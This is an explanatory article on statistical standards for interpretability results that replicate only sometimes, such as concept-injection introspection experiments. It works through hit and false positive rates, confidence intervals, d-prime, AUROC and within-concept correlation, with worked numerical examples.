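# Statistical standards for interpretability findings that replicate only sometimes

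## What does it mean for an effect to appear only sometimes?

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a trained AI model. In most experiments, researchers measure or alter part of the model's internal computation and look for a matching change in what the model does. Some effects appear in almost every trial, but those that appear in only a minority are harder to judge. A success rate of one in five could come from a weak but general effect, a strong effect that only some inputs trigger, or a quirk of the set-up that would vanish if someone reworded the prompt.

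The best-known case comes from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Jack Lindsey (2026) planted concepts in the internal activity of several Claude models and asked the models whether they detected anything. The best performers reported the planted concept and named it correctly about 20% of the time. Anthropic put the study online in October 2025, and other groups have since run versions of it on openly available models.

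### Activations, steering vectors and trials

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the model keeps a long list of numbers and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the list and adds the result back in. This running list is called the residual stream. Activations are the numbers a network computes while processing an input, and the injection experiments concern those in the residual stream at a chosen layer. Gemma3-27B, an open model from Google, has 62 layers and keeps 5,376 numbers per token.

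A list of 5,376 numbers is also a point in a space of 5,376 dimensions, and many concepts correspond, at least roughly, to directions in that space. To find the direction for "bread", an experimenter records the activations at one layer while the model processes the request "Tell me about bread", then subtracts the average activations for the same request about a hundred other words. The remainder is the steering vector for bread:

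v(bread) = h(bread) − average h over the baseline words

The experimenter can now add this vector to the residual stream while the model works on something unrelated:

new h = h + α · v(bread)

Concept injection means adding a concept's vector, multiplied by a strength α, to a model's activations while asking the model whether it notices anything. Injecting a bread vector at moderate strength tends to make a model talk about bread. Strengths do not carry over from one model to another. Lindsey got his best results in Claude Opus 4.1 at strengths 2 and 4, while *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) used strengths 7 to 10 in Meta's Llama 3.1 405B.

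The randomness comes from how the model writes its answer. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most probable one, so the same prompt with the same injection gives the same answer every time, apart from small numerical differences. At temperature 1 the software draws the next token at random according to those probabilities, so the same injection can produce a yes on one run and a no on the next. Lindsey used temperature 0 for the transcripts he displays and temperature 1 for all the rates.

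A trial is one prompt, one injection (a given concept at a given layer and strength), one sampled answer, and one verdict on that answer. A control trial is the same but with nothing injected. Three rates summarise a batch of trials. The hit rate is the share of injection trials on which the model reports an injection. The identification rate is the share of injection trials on which it also names the right concept. The false positive rate is the share of control trials on which the model reports an injection.

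### The concept-injection experiment

Lindsey's prompt is a short scripted conversation. A researcher tells the model that he has access to its internals, that he can inject "thoughts" into its mind, and that he will do so on half of the trials. The model replies "Ok." The researcher then announces Trial 1 and asks whether the model detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about.

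Lindsey made the injected steering vectors from 50 randomly selected words, including "dust", "sadness" and "algorithms". Each injection started just before the words "Trial 1" and continued while the model wrote its answer. He tested four injection strengths (1, 2, 4 and 8) at roughly evenly spaced layers in nine production Claude models. He also tested "helpful-only" variants, which Anthropic had trained to avoid refusals, and some base models, which are trained only to predict text.

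Because the vector is still pushing on the model while it answers, a mention of bread after a bread injection is no surprise. The scoring rules try to deal with this. Lindsey had another model, Claude Sonnet 4, grade each answer, and a trial counted as a success only if the answer met all four of these conditions:

1. It says yes to the question about an injected thought.
2. It names the injected concept, or something closely related.
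3. The yes comes before, or together with, the first mention of the concept.
4. It is coherent, with no garbled text and no hallucinated context.

The third condition matters most to the argument because a model that reports an injection before naming the injected concept cannot have inferred the injection from its own words. Anthropic's *Signs of introspection in large language models* (2025), a plain-language summary of the study, contrasts these successes with an earlier demonstration in which a steered Claude talked constantly about the Golden Gate Bridge and seemed to notice its fixation only after mentioning the bridge repeatedly.

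The grading instructions are strict in some places and loose in others. An answer fails if its first word is the injected concept. Under the coherence instruction, which appears in full in the web version of *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, an answer also fails if the model denies having thoughts or being able to introspect. But "I find myself being drawn to the idea of" followed by the word is listed as an acceptable answer, even though it includes no yes and no mention of an injection. The study does not report how many successes were of this kind.

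### The headline rates

Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at its best strength and best layer, which was about two thirds of the way through the model. Opus 4 did about as well, and the other production models did worse. Lindsey reports 0 false positives in 100 control trials for the production models. Several helpful-only variants produced false positives, some at a high rate.

Base models, by contrast, said yes fairly often whether or not anything had been injected, and none had a success rate above its false positive rate. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) later reported the same pattern in the base version of Gemma3-27B, which had a false positive rate of 42.3% and a hit rate between 39.5% and 41.7% at strengths up to 4. The hit rate alone would look like a stronger result than Lindsey's, but the answers carry no information about whether an injection took place.

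The 20% success rate and the 0% false positive rate use different criteria. A success must meet all four conditions, whereas a false positive requires only a yes, since a control trial has no concept to name. The comparison therefore, if anything, understates the effect, because the plain hit rate at that setting must be at least 20%. In the assistant version of Gemma3-27B at strength 2, the hit rate was more than double the identification rate (10.8% versus 4.6%).

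Lindsey does not state how many trials the 20% figure is based on. His appendix gives 50 trials for each combination of model, strength and layer, with the concept drawn at random from the word list each time. The 20% probably comes from one such combination, which would mean about 10 successes in 50, since a variant of the prompt that Lindsey presents as giving similar results scored 18% "out of 50 trials", or 9 successes. He also does not give the number of layers in the sweep, so readers cannot tell how many combinations he chose the best from. If "at random" means that a word could be drawn more than once, 50 draws from a list of 50 would cover only about 32 different words.

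### What the failures look like

Four trials in five failed even at the best setting, and they failed in several ways. At low strengths the typical answer is a plain denial, much as on a control trial. The injection may have been too faint to register in some of these cases, but that cannot be the whole explanation, since Lindsey points out that some concepts go undetected at strengths that are sufficient for others.

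Some answers fail the scoring rules even though the injection clearly influenced their wording. With the "ocean" vector in place, one answer reported no injected thought and added that the ocean "remains calm and undisturbed". At later layers, the model can also report the injection too late. One answer began with a denial, used the word "amphitheaters" mid-sentence, and only then reported an injection about amphitheaters.

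High injection strengths cause what Lindsey calls "brain damage", in which the injected concept takes over the answer. Injecting "dust" produced a remark about a tiny speck of dust, as though dust were actually present, and injecting "vegetables" produced the statement that fruits and vegetables "are good for me". At still higher strengths, the output is often garbled. Anthropic's summary describes a "sweet spot" between too weak and too strong, which varies by concept.

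A garbled answer is very little evidence about detection, but the experimenter must still decide whether to count it. Lindsey counts it as a failure, while Lederman and Mahowald remove garbled, off-topic and hallucinated answers before they compute a rate. Suppose that 100 injection trials yield 20 hits, 40 denials and 40 garbled answers. The hit rate is 20% by Lindsey's convention (20 of 100) and 33% by Lederman and Mahowald's (20 of 60). Comparing percentages from different studies of concept injection therefore requires checking the denominator used in each study.

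### Four kinds of intermittence

An effect may appear in only some repeated samples of one item, or for only some items, settings, or models. An item is whatever the experimenter changes between trials while keeping the procedure the same, which in these studies is the injected concept. Lindsey's 20% comes from one model in one setting. Each trial uses a new concept and a new randomly sampled answer, so the figure averages over both items and samples.

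**Across samples and across items.** Such an average can describe very different models. One model might detect every concept with probability 0.2, while another always detects a fifth of the concepts and never detects the rest. If each concept is tested once, both models should succeed on about 10 concepts in 50, and the data can't distinguish them. In general, if p is the success probability for a given concept, a single trial on a randomly drawn concept succeeds with probability equal to the average of p, however widely p varies between concepts. Repeating the trial on the same concept distinguishes the models, because the chance that two trials both succeed is the average of p², which equals the square of the average of p plus the variance of p. That chance is 4% for the first model and 20% for the second.

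The team behind *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, drawn from Anthropic, its fellowship programme, MIT and the research centre Constellation, ran the repeats. They gave Gemma3-27B 500 concepts with 100 trials each, at one layer and one strength. The average hit rate was 38.2%, and it describes few of the concepts well. The model detected 55 of them at least 90% of the time and 63 of them never. The team calls the distribution roughly bimodal, which is fair as a description of the two ends. But 382 concepts, about three quarters, lie in between, so both kinds of intermittence are at work. (The repeats are not quite pure. The team also varied the trial number in the prompt from 1 to 10, and the model that graded the answers adds some noise of its own.)

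The two kinds raise different statistical questions. For a single concept, the question is how likely the model is to say yes, and more samples of that concept make the estimate more precise but give no information about other concepts. For a claim about concepts in general, the question is how the success probability varies over some population of concepts, so the number and choice of concepts matter more than the number of samples. In Gemma, the differences between concepts are partly systematic, since a regression on the steering vectors alone explained 44.4% of the variance in hit rates. Garlic, thunderstorms and scorpions did well. Irony and karma scored zero, but so did pillows and silk. Lindsey found nearly the reverse in Opus 4.1, which did best on abstract nouns such as justice and betrayal. He measured identification, not detection, so the two results need not conflict, but the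 rate on one word list is clearly a poor guide to the rate on another.

Even a very large experiment can fail to separate variation across repeated samples from variation across items. Lederman and Mahowald ran 61,575 injection trials on Qwen3-235B, a large open model from Alibaba, with one trial for every combination of 821 concepts, 15 layers and 5 strengths. The trials cover layers and strengths in detail but never repeat a concept at the same layer and strength.

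An effect can appear in some settings and not in others. Changing the layer alone moved the hit rate in that experiment from 3.6% to 53.9%. In Llama 3.1 405B the range was 4.3% to 31.7%. The wording of the prompt can matter just as much. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) tested a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that by default denied any injection. Adding a document arguing that AI introspection is possible raised sensitivity to injection from 0.3% to 39.9%, and false positives by only 0.6%. Details that no one would think to report can matter too. In Gemma3-27B the zero false positive rate holds for trial numbers 1 to 10, but a prompt that says "Trial 30" reliably produces a report of an injected thought about apples.

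When an effect varies across settings, running more trials at the chosen setting does not resolve the question of how the experimenter chose it. A rate measured at a setting fixed in advance is an ordinary estimate, but the highest rate among many settings tends to be an overestimate. Lindsey's 20% was selected in this second way. It helps to check whether neighbouring settings do nearly as well, because chance alone would not tend to produce high rates at adjacent layers. His results for Opus 4.1 peak at one specific layer, though the peak is not always as sharp in other models.

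When an effect appears in some models but not others, the right sample size depends on the claim. The claim that Opus 4.1 sometimes detects injections can be tested with trials on Opus 4.1 alone, and a null result in another model doesn't count against it. But if the claim is that detection improves as models become more capable, each model counts as one observation, however many trials are run on it. Lindsey tested nine production models from one company. The two most capable performed best, but among the rest, performance did not correlate strongly with capability. Anthropic suggests in its summary that introspection could become more reliable as models improve, but the evidence for this trend rests mainly on two closely related models. Lindsey lists the uncontrolled differences between Claude models among the study's limitations.

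Comparing checkpoints of a single model is cleaner because the architecture and early training stay the same. *Mechanisms* tested successive versions of OLMo-3.1-32B, an open model whose developers release snapshots from each stage of training. After supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, the hit rate was 11.5 percentage points below the false positive rate. After the next stage, which trains the model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, it was 9.8 points above. Whether OLMo-3.1-32B shows the effect therefore depends on which snapshot is tested.

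## How much evidence is a 20% success rate?

A 20% success rate on a yes-or-no question should be compared with how often the subject says yes when the correct answer is no. Claude Opus 4.1 said no in every control trial that Lindsey ran, in which nothing had been injected, so its false positive rate appears to be close to zero. Against that baseline, even a handful of hits can be strong evidence. The 50% that coin-tossing would give is the right benchmark only for a subject that guesses yes half the time.

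The calculations below use, as an example, 10 hits in 50 injection trials and 0 false positives in 100 control trials. These counts fit Lindsey's published rates, though his 20% probably, but not certainly, means 10 in 50. The calculations also assume that the trials were independent and the setting was fixed in advance, both of which are doubtful for the real experiment.

### Comparing injection trials with control trials

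Suppose that injection made no difference to the model's answers. The ten yeses would then fall at random among the 150 trials, and the chance that all ten would land in the 50 injection trials is

p = (50/150) × (49/149) × (48/148) × … × (41/141) ≈ 0.000009

or about 1 in 114,000. This calculation is Fisher's exact test. It is one-sided here, because only an excess of yeses on the injection trials would count in favour of detection.

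Far fewer hits would have made chance an unlikely explanation. With the same controls and no false positives, three hits in 50 give p = 0.036 and five give p = 0.004. A much higher hit rate can provide little evidence if the model also often says yes on control trials, as the base models did. For example, a model that says yes on 30 of 50 injection trials and 55 of 100 control trials has a hit rate of 60%, but p is about 0.34. If injection made no difference, a gap at least that large would occur by chance in about a third of such experiments.

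One of Lindsey's side experiments shows the same thing with real data. He asked Opus 4.1 "Are you experiencing anything unusual?" without explaining the set-up. Injection raised the share of yes answers from 20% to 42%. That is twice the headline success rate, but if both figures come from 50 trials, p is only about 0.015, because the model said yes fairly often even without injection. Lindsey judged only 2 of the 50 answers suggestive of introspective awareness.

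A tiny p-value rules out luck, so it shows that injection changed the answers. It doesn't show whether the model detected the injection or the injection simply made it more likely to answer yes.

### Intervals for the two rates

Fisher's test doesn't say how large either rate is. For that, statisticians use a confidence interval, a range computed by a method that captures the true rate in a stated share of repeated experiments, usually 95%. The textbook formula for a proportion p̂ observed in n trials is

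p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

This formula fails at 0 of 100. The term under the root is zero, so the interval runs from 0% to 0%, which wrongly implies that 100 trials establish the rate exactly. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, showed that the formula is also erratic when the true rate is small but not zero. When the true rate is 0.5%, the nominal 95% interval contains it 94.5% of the time with 591 trials but only 79.2% of the time with 592. False positive rates in concept-injection studies may well be that small.

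The Clopper-Pearson interval avoids the problem by working directly from the binomial distribution, which gives the probability of each possible count. Its lower limit is the rate at which a count as high as the observed one, or higher, would have a probability of 2.5%. Its upper limit is the rate at which a count as low as the observed one, or lower, would have a probability of 2.5%. For the illustrative case the results are:

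- hit rate, 10 of 50: 10.0% to 33.7%
- false positive rate, 0 of 100: 0% to 3.6%

The 95% Clopper-Pearson interval contains the true rate at least 95% of the time, whatever that rate is. It is wider as a result, and Brown and colleagues call it "wastefully conservative". One alternative they recommend, the Wilson interval, gives 11.2% to 33.0% for 10 of 50, so the choice makes little difference here. They also recommend the Jeffreys interval, but they consider its upper limit too small when the count is zero, and in a modified version they replace it with the Clopper-Pearson limit. For 0 of 30, this raises the upper limit from 8.0% to 11.6%.

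The true hit rate could plausibly be anywhere from one in ten to one in three, a wide range for a headline figure. The evidence that injection changes the answers is much stronger. Even if the false positive rate were really 3.6%, the top of its interval, only about one in 100,000 experiments would produce ten or more yes answers in 50 trials.

### What "0% false positives" means

If the true false positive rate is f, the chance of n control trials without a single yes is (1 − f)ⁿ. To find the largest f that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5% and solve:

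(1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − f) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0

For small f, ln(1 − f) is close to −f, so f ≈ 3/n, which is called the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend the rule to surgeons for series of more than 30 patients and credit it to the statistician James Hanley. They worried that a surgeon who had seen no disasters in a short series of operations would conclude that the operation was safe, so they advise looking at the interval between zero and the upper limit instead.

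The rule of three puts the whole 5% in one tail. The two-sided Clopper-Pearson interval puts 2.5% there, which changes the 3 to about 3.7:

upper limit = 1 − 0.025^(1/n) ≈ 3.7/n

So one author can describe 0 of 100 as "under 3%" and another as "under 3.6%" without either having made a mistake.

| Control trials, all without a false positive | Rule of three | Exact two-sided upper limit |
|---|---|---|
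| 30 (Lederman and Mahowald, Qwen3-235B) | 10% | 11.6% |
| 50 (Lederman and Mahowald, Llama 3.1 405B) | 6% | 7.1% |
| 100 (Lindsey, Claude production models) | 3% | 3.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.37% |
| 3,700 | 0.08% | 0.1% |

The entry for Lindsey assumes 100 control trials on each production model, which is the natural reading of his sentence. If he instead split 100 trials across the nine models, each had about 11, and the upper limit for any one model would be about 28%.

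Lederman and Mahowald report 0% false positives for both of their models, but they ran only these few dozen control trials against tens of thousands of injection trials. The shortage of controls hardly matters at the layers where detection works best, because the hit rates there are far above any false positive rate consistent with the controls. It matters more at the weakest layers. Qwen's hit rate falls to 3.6% at layer 80, and a model that said yes 3.6% of the time with no injection would still have about a one in three chance of never saying yes in 30 control trials. Lederman and Mahowald correctly say that detection was above zero at every layer, but the hit rate needs to be compared with the false positive rate, which may not be zero.

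More injection trials cannot fix this, because they don't measure what the model does without an injection. Another 1,000 control trials on Qwen would have made the experiment less than 2% larger and, if none had produced a false positive, would have brought the upper limit below 0.4%.

### Sensitivity and caution

A model can miss an injection because nothing inside it registered the change, or because something did and the model still answered no. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to analyse perception experiments, separates these two possibilities.

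The theory assumes that every trial produces some internal evidence for an injection. The amount follows a bell curve across trials, and injecting a concept shifts the whole curve towards higher values. The model outputs "yes" whenever the evidence exceeds a threshold. Sensitivity is the distance between the control curve and the injection curve, and caution is the height of the threshold. Lowering the threshold produces more hits and more false positives but does not move the curves.

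D-prime is the distance between the curves in standard deviations. If H is the hit rate and F the false positive rate, then

d′ = Φ⁻¹(H) − Φ⁻¹(F)

Φ⁻¹ converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 20% becomes −0.84 and 0.5% becomes −2.58. A model that answers yes equally often with and without an injection has a d-prime of 0, whether it answers yes rarely or often.

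If the observed false positive rate is exactly 0%, d-prime is infinite because Φ⁻¹(0) is minus infinity, so researchers adjust zero counts first. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) altered the activations of eight open models and asked them whether anything had changed. It replaces a rate of 0 with 1/(2N) and a rate of 1 with 1 − 1/(2N), where N is the number of trials. This turns 0 of 100 into 0.5% and gives the illustrative case a d-prime of 1.73. Another common correction adds half a success to each count and one trial to each total, which gives 1.76.

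The agreement between the two corrections is a little misleading, because both put the false positive rate at about 0.5%, and 100 control trials are too few to establish that. The same data are also compatible with a true rate of 3.6%, which would make d-prime only about 1.0, or 0.1%, which would make it about 2.2.

The correction also caps d-prime. As a check on his method, Ferrara trained one model to report interventions, and it answered all 100 intervention trials and all 100 control trials correctly. Its d-prime was 5.15, the largest value the correction allows with 100 trials of each kind. With 1,000 of each, a perfect record would have given 6.58. A d-prime from a perfect or near-perfect record therefore depends as much on the number of trials as on the model.

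A d-prime of about 1.75 would be respectable in a perception experiment. Under the bell-curve model, a subject with that sensitivity and a threshold halfway between the curves would have about 81% hits and 19% false positives. A detector with 20% hits and almost no false positives has the same sensitivity but a stricter threshold, so a low hit rate is compatible with quite good detection.

The d-prime doesn't show whether language models work this way, because one hit rate and one false positive rate will always fit some pair of curves and some threshold. Testing the statistical model behind it requires a more graded measure than yes-or-no answers. Lederman and Mahowald looked at trials in which the language model denied an injection, and used its intermediate layers to estimate how strongly it favored "yes" over "no", as a ratio. In the middle layers, this ratio was often 10 to 1,000 times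 its level in control trials, and it dropped again near the output. Injection lowered the ratio on unrelated questions whose correct answer was "no", so a general push towards "yes" does not explain the rise. At least some of the misses therefore seem to come from a high threshold for answering "yes".

AUROC measures the same separation without assuming bell curves. Give every trial a score g, such as the probability that the model assigns to "yes", and then draw one injection trial and one control trial at random:

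AUROC = P(g injection > g control) + ½ P(g injection = g control)

A score that carries no information gives 0.5, and a score that always ranks the injection trial higher gives 1. If the score is a bare yes or no, most pairs are ties and the formula reduces to

AUROC = (1 + H − F)/2

The illustrative case has an AUROC of only 0.60 despite a p-value of 0.000009 because the two numbers measure different things. The p-value measures the evidence that injection and control trials differ at all. The AUROC measures how well a single answer tells them apart, and in four out of five injection trials the model answers no, just as it would in a control trial. Scoring the strength of the answer can recover some of the information lost by scoring only yes or no. One model in Ferrara's study, Qwen2.5-7B, gave the same answer on every trial he could score, that nothing had changed, so its AUROC was exactly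 0.5. Its confidence in that answer was lower when he had intervened, and scoring the confidence gave an AUROC of 0.647.

For yes-or-no answers, AUROC depends only on the difference between the hit rate and the false positive rate. Lindsey ranks his models by a similar difference, the rate of correct identification minus the false positive rate. A hit rate of 20% with no false positives therefore has the same AUROC, 0.60, as a hit rate of 60% with 40% false positives. But d-prime is about 1.75 for the first pair and 0.5 for the second, because it gives more weight to false positives when they are rare. How much weight they should get depends on what someone wants to do with the reports.

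### How far to trust a single report

Lindsey's prompt tells the model that half of the trials contain an injection. Outside the laboratory, the thing worth reporting might be present in one case in a hundred. Bayes' rule gives the probability that a positive report is right. If π is the share of cases that contain something to report, then

P(something there | yes) = πH / (πH + (1 − π)F)

If 100 of 10,000 cases contain something to detect, a model with a 20% hit rate correctly reports 20 of them. With a false positive rate of 3.6%, it also raises about 356 false alarms among the other 9,900 cases, so only about 5% of its 376 reports are right. If the false positive rate is 0.1%, it raises about 10 false alarms, and 67% of its reports are right.

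| True false positive rate (hit rate 20%) | d-prime | AUROC, yes or no | Reports that are right, 1% base rate | Reports that are right, 50% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.2 | 0.60 | 67% | 99.5% |
| 0.5% | 1.7 | 0.60 | 29% | 98% |
| 3.6% | 1.0 | 0.58 | 5% | 85% |

Every row is compatible with 0 false positives in 100 trials. The remaining uncertainty about the false positive rate is tolerable in an experiment with injections on half of the trials, but at a base rate of 1%, reports could either deserve immediate attention or nearly all be false alarms. AUROC barely changes from row to row, so it is a poor guide to how much to trust a report when injections are rare.

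A denial is very weak evidence of absence in any of these rows. The model misses four cases in five, so a "no" lowers the probability that something is there only from 1% to about 0.8%. At best, occasional detection could be useful when the model reports that something is there.

*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2002) warns that an upper limit chosen to be conservative, like the 3.6% here, can backfire when it is used in a further calculation. The 5% in the last row is a bad case, and a reader who mistakes it for the best estimate will discard reports that may be quite reliable. Combining limits makes the problem worse. Also using the bottom of the hit-rate interval (10%) lowers the 5% to under 3%, and *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that the pessimism then exceeds the level intended for either limit.

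The alternative is to average over the possible false positive rates, weighting each by how plausible it is given the data. This requires a prior, which specifies how plausible each rate was before the experiment. Without specific information, one standard choice is to treat all rates from 0% to 100% as equally plausible. After 100 clean trials, the chance of a false positive on the next control trial is then about 1%, and at a base rate of 1%, a report is right about 17% of the time. The Jeffreys prior, also standard, gives more weight to rates near 0% and 100%. Under this prior, the chance of a false positive is about 0.5%, and a report is right about 29% of the time. With so few controls, the answer depends heavily on the choice of prior.

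*The Role of Informative Priors* recommends using whatever real information exists about the rate. For concept injection, that information is mixed. Opus 4.1 gave no false positives, but several helpful-only models did, and changing the trial number in the prompt was enough to produce them in Gemma3-27B. Control trials that all use the same wording can't reveal this kind of failure, no matter how many are run.

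## How many independent observations are there?

The p-value and the intervals for 10 hits in 50 trials assume that the trials are independent. That assumption fails when an experimenter injects the same concept many times. Every trial on "bread" uses the same steering vector, so a model that missed it ten times will probably miss it again. Twenty samples of bread therefore carry less information about concepts in general than one sample each of twenty concepts. Related observations, such as those that share a concept, a prompt or a model, form what statisticians call a cluster.

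### Two ways to reach 20%

Testing each concept repeatedly can distinguish the two models compared earlier. The uniform model has a 20% chance of detecting any concept on each trial, while the all-or-nothing model always detects a fifth of the concepts and never detects the rest. Suppose an experimenter injects 50 concepts 20 times each and gets 200 successes in 1,000 trials. With the uniform model, most concepts would have between 2 and 6 successes, and each would have about a 1% chance (0.8²⁰) of having none. With the all-or-nothing model, 10 concepts would have 20 successes and the other 40 would have none.

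Averages hide similar differences elsewhere in interpretability. *An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis* describes a steering vector for opinions on gun rights. The vector's average effect rose smoothly with steering strength, but a significant fraction of examples moved the opposite way. The paper recommends reporting the variance alongside the mean.

### The design effect

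Let p be the success probability for a given concept and p̄ its average over concepts. The within-concept correlation is the share of the total variance that lies between concepts:

ρ = Var(p) / (p̄(1 − p̄))

The correlation is 0 for the uniform model and 1 for the all-or-nothing model. If the average success rate is 20%, a correlation of 0.4 means that success probabilities differ between concepts with a standard deviation of about 25 percentage points.

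With k concepts and m samples of each, the variance of the overall success rate is

Var(p)/k + (average of p(1 − p))/(km)

More samples per concept shrink only the part that contains m. Rewriting the sum in terms of ρ gives

p̄(1 − p̄)/(km) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The expression before the bracket is the variance that km independent trials would have. The bracket is the design effect, which *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces to Kish's work on survey sampling in 1965. Dividing the number of trials by the design effect gives the effective sample size, and the standard error grows by its square root. For 50 concepts, 20 samples each and a correlation of 0.4:

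design effect = 1 + 19 × 0.4 = 8.6

effective sample size = 1,000 / 8.6 ≈ 116

standard error = √(0.2 × 0.8 / 1,000) × √8.6 ≈ 1.3 × 2.9 ≈ 3.7 percentage points

| 50 concepts, 20 samples each, 20% average | Uniform | Correlation 0.4 | All-or-nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts with no successes | 0.6 | 19 | 40 |
| Concepts with 10 or more successes | 0.1 | 8 | 10 |
| Effective sample size | 1,000 | 116 | 50 |
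| Standard error (percentage points) | 1.3 | 3.7 | 5.7 |

The counts in the middle column are expected values under a beta distribution of success probabilities, one common choice.

As m grows, the effective sample size approaches k/ρ, which is 125 here. Sampling the same 50 concepts without limit would therefore add the equivalent of only nine independent trials.

Even Lindsey's 50 trials may amount to fewer than 50 independent observations if his random draws repeated some words. A correlation of 0.4 between trials that share a word would cut the effective sample size to about 36 and widen the interval for the hit rate by roughly 18%.

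### How strong the correlation is in practice

Repeated answers from language models can be strongly correlated. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, asked seven open models to judge, ten times per item, whether an answer was correct. On the half of their benchmark with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the correlations ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, so ten judgments were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. For the most correlated model in their main prompt condition, they calculate that doubling the judgments to twenty would raise the effective number only from 1.116 to 1.123. Correlation also matters for grading in concept injection experiments, where the grader is usually a model. Asking it the same question several times may remove little of its error.

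The correlation can also be much lower. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when language models name individuals in their answers, found a correlation of 0.258 with 20 answers per prompt, which made 2,400 answers equivalent to 407 independent ones. Correcting for correlation makes little difference when prompts rarely repeat. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) examined votes from Chatbot Arena, where people compare two models' answers, and found that allowing for correlation within prompts left the standard errors practically unchanged.

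At temperature 0, repeated runs are nearly identical. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, has 225 items and 6,750 runs, or 30 runs per item. Treating the runs as independent would make its standard errors too small by a factor of about 5.5, the square root of 30.

Lowering the temperature to remove sampling noise can also change the quantity under study, which is why Miller (2024) advises against it in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. If a single token decides the answer, a model with a 20% chance of outputting yes for each concept would output no for all of them at temperature 0, and its hit rate would fall from 20% to zero.

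### Which concepts Gemma detects

The best data on differences between concepts come from *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, which ran 100 trials on each of 500 concepts in Gemma3-27B. To study why some concepts do better than others, the paper split them at a hit rate of 32%, giving 242 "success" concepts and 258 "failure" concepts. A "failure" concept can therefore still have a hit rate of 31%.

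The team chose the threshold from the data. For each candidate value, they fitted a linear discriminant analysis, which looks for the direction that best separates two groups, to the steering vectors. They kept the threshold with the highest cross-validated F1 score, a measure that penalises both missed successes and false ones. The steering vectors therefore separate best at 32%, but the hit rates need not have a gap there. The threshold is also close to the median of 30%. With 100 trials, a measured rate near 32% has a standard error of almost 5 points, so a rerun would move some concepts across the threshold.

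The discriminant analysis put concepts in the right group with a balanced accuracy of 75.6%, where guessing would give 50%. This figure is probably optimistic, because cross-validation tested the fitted direction on concepts left out of the fit, but all 500 concepts were used to choose the threshold. Choosing the threshold again within each training set would avoid this. The bias is unlikely to be large, since the team tuned only one number this way.

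The regression that explained 44.4% of the variance in hit rates is safer evidence because it needs no threshold and the team chose its tuning parameter separately within each training set. A single direction, the difference between the average success vector and the average failure vector, explained 30.9%. Features measured in later layers, after the injection, explained 62.4%. With 100 trials per concept, sampling noise makes up less than 2% of the variance in the measured rates, so most of the variance that the regression on steering vectors leaves unexplained must have another source, such as real differences that a linear formula misses.

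The published rates also put a rough lower limit on the within-concept correlation. In the baseline condition of one experiment, the hit rate was 66.1% for success concepts and 8.8% for failure concepts. Even if every concept within a group had the same hit rate, that gap would imply a correlation of about 0.35, so 0.4 is a realistic value for Gemma. The 50,000 trials are therefore worth at most about 1,400 independent ones as evidence about the average over concepts. The standard error of that average is at least 1.3 percentage points, whereas treating every trial as independent would give 0.2.

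Even the 500 concepts are not fully independent. They fall into 20 semantic categories, and some steering vectors point in very similar directions. The cosine similarity between pairs of vectors has a standard deviation of 0.281, compared with about 0.014 for random directions in 5,376 dimensions. If related concepts tend to succeed or fail together, an analyst should treat each category as a cluster.

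### Computing the error bars

The simplest method is to compute one success rate per concept and treat those rates as the data. If s is their standard deviation across k concepts, the standard error is s/√k. In the example with a correlation of 0.4, s is about 26 points, so the standard error is 26/√50, or 3.7 points, the same as the design effect gives.

When concepts have different numbers of trials, an analyst can use clustered standard errors, which Miller recommends for evaluations with related questions. Score each trial y as 1 or 0, subtract the overall average ȳ, add up the remainders within each concept, and then combine the n trials as follows:

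SE = (1/n) × √( Σ over concepts of (Σ over trials of (y − ȳ))² )

When trials on the same concept vary independently, their deviations from the mean largely cancel, but when the trials always agree, the deviations add up and the standard error grows. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found a clustered standard error of 1.34 points, compared with 0.44 from the ordinary formula. This threefold gap came from different questions about the same passage, although *evalci* (2026), a software library that automates such calculations, cites it as an effect of repeated sampling. Miller separately warns against pooling repeated answers to one question.

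Clustered standard errors need a reasonable number of clusters. They work well with 50 concepts, but with five they are unreliable and usually too small. They are also zero when there are no successes, as with the textbook formula.

**Bootstrapping over concepts** suits statistics with no simple formula for the standard error, such as d-prime or AUROC. The analyst draws 50 concepts at random from the original 50, allowing repeats, keeps all the trials for each one drawn, and recomputes the statistic. After thousands of such draws, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. Drawing individual trials instead would again treat trials of the same concept as independent. Ferrara bootstraps benchmark items and keeps each intervention trial with its matching control trial. The bootstrap can't measure the uncertainty in a false-positive rate of zero, because every redrawn set of controls also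 contains no false positives.

**Beta-binomial models** are more useful when rates are close to zero or there are few trials per concept. They draw each concept's success probability from a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, and estimate the mean probability and the correlation between trials of the same concept. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) recommends them over the shortcut of putting an effective sample size into the Clopper-Pearson formula, which requires a whole number of independent trials.

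Suppose 100 control trials with a single prompt wording produce no false positives, and false positive rates vary enough between wordings that trials sharing a wording have a correlation of 0.1. The effective sample size is about 9, and the shortcut gives an upper limit of 28% for the average rate across wordings. The beta-binomial model gives 13%. Both are far above the 3% from the rule of three, which applies only to the wording used. The 0.1 is an assumption, since nobody can estimate variation between wordings from one wording.

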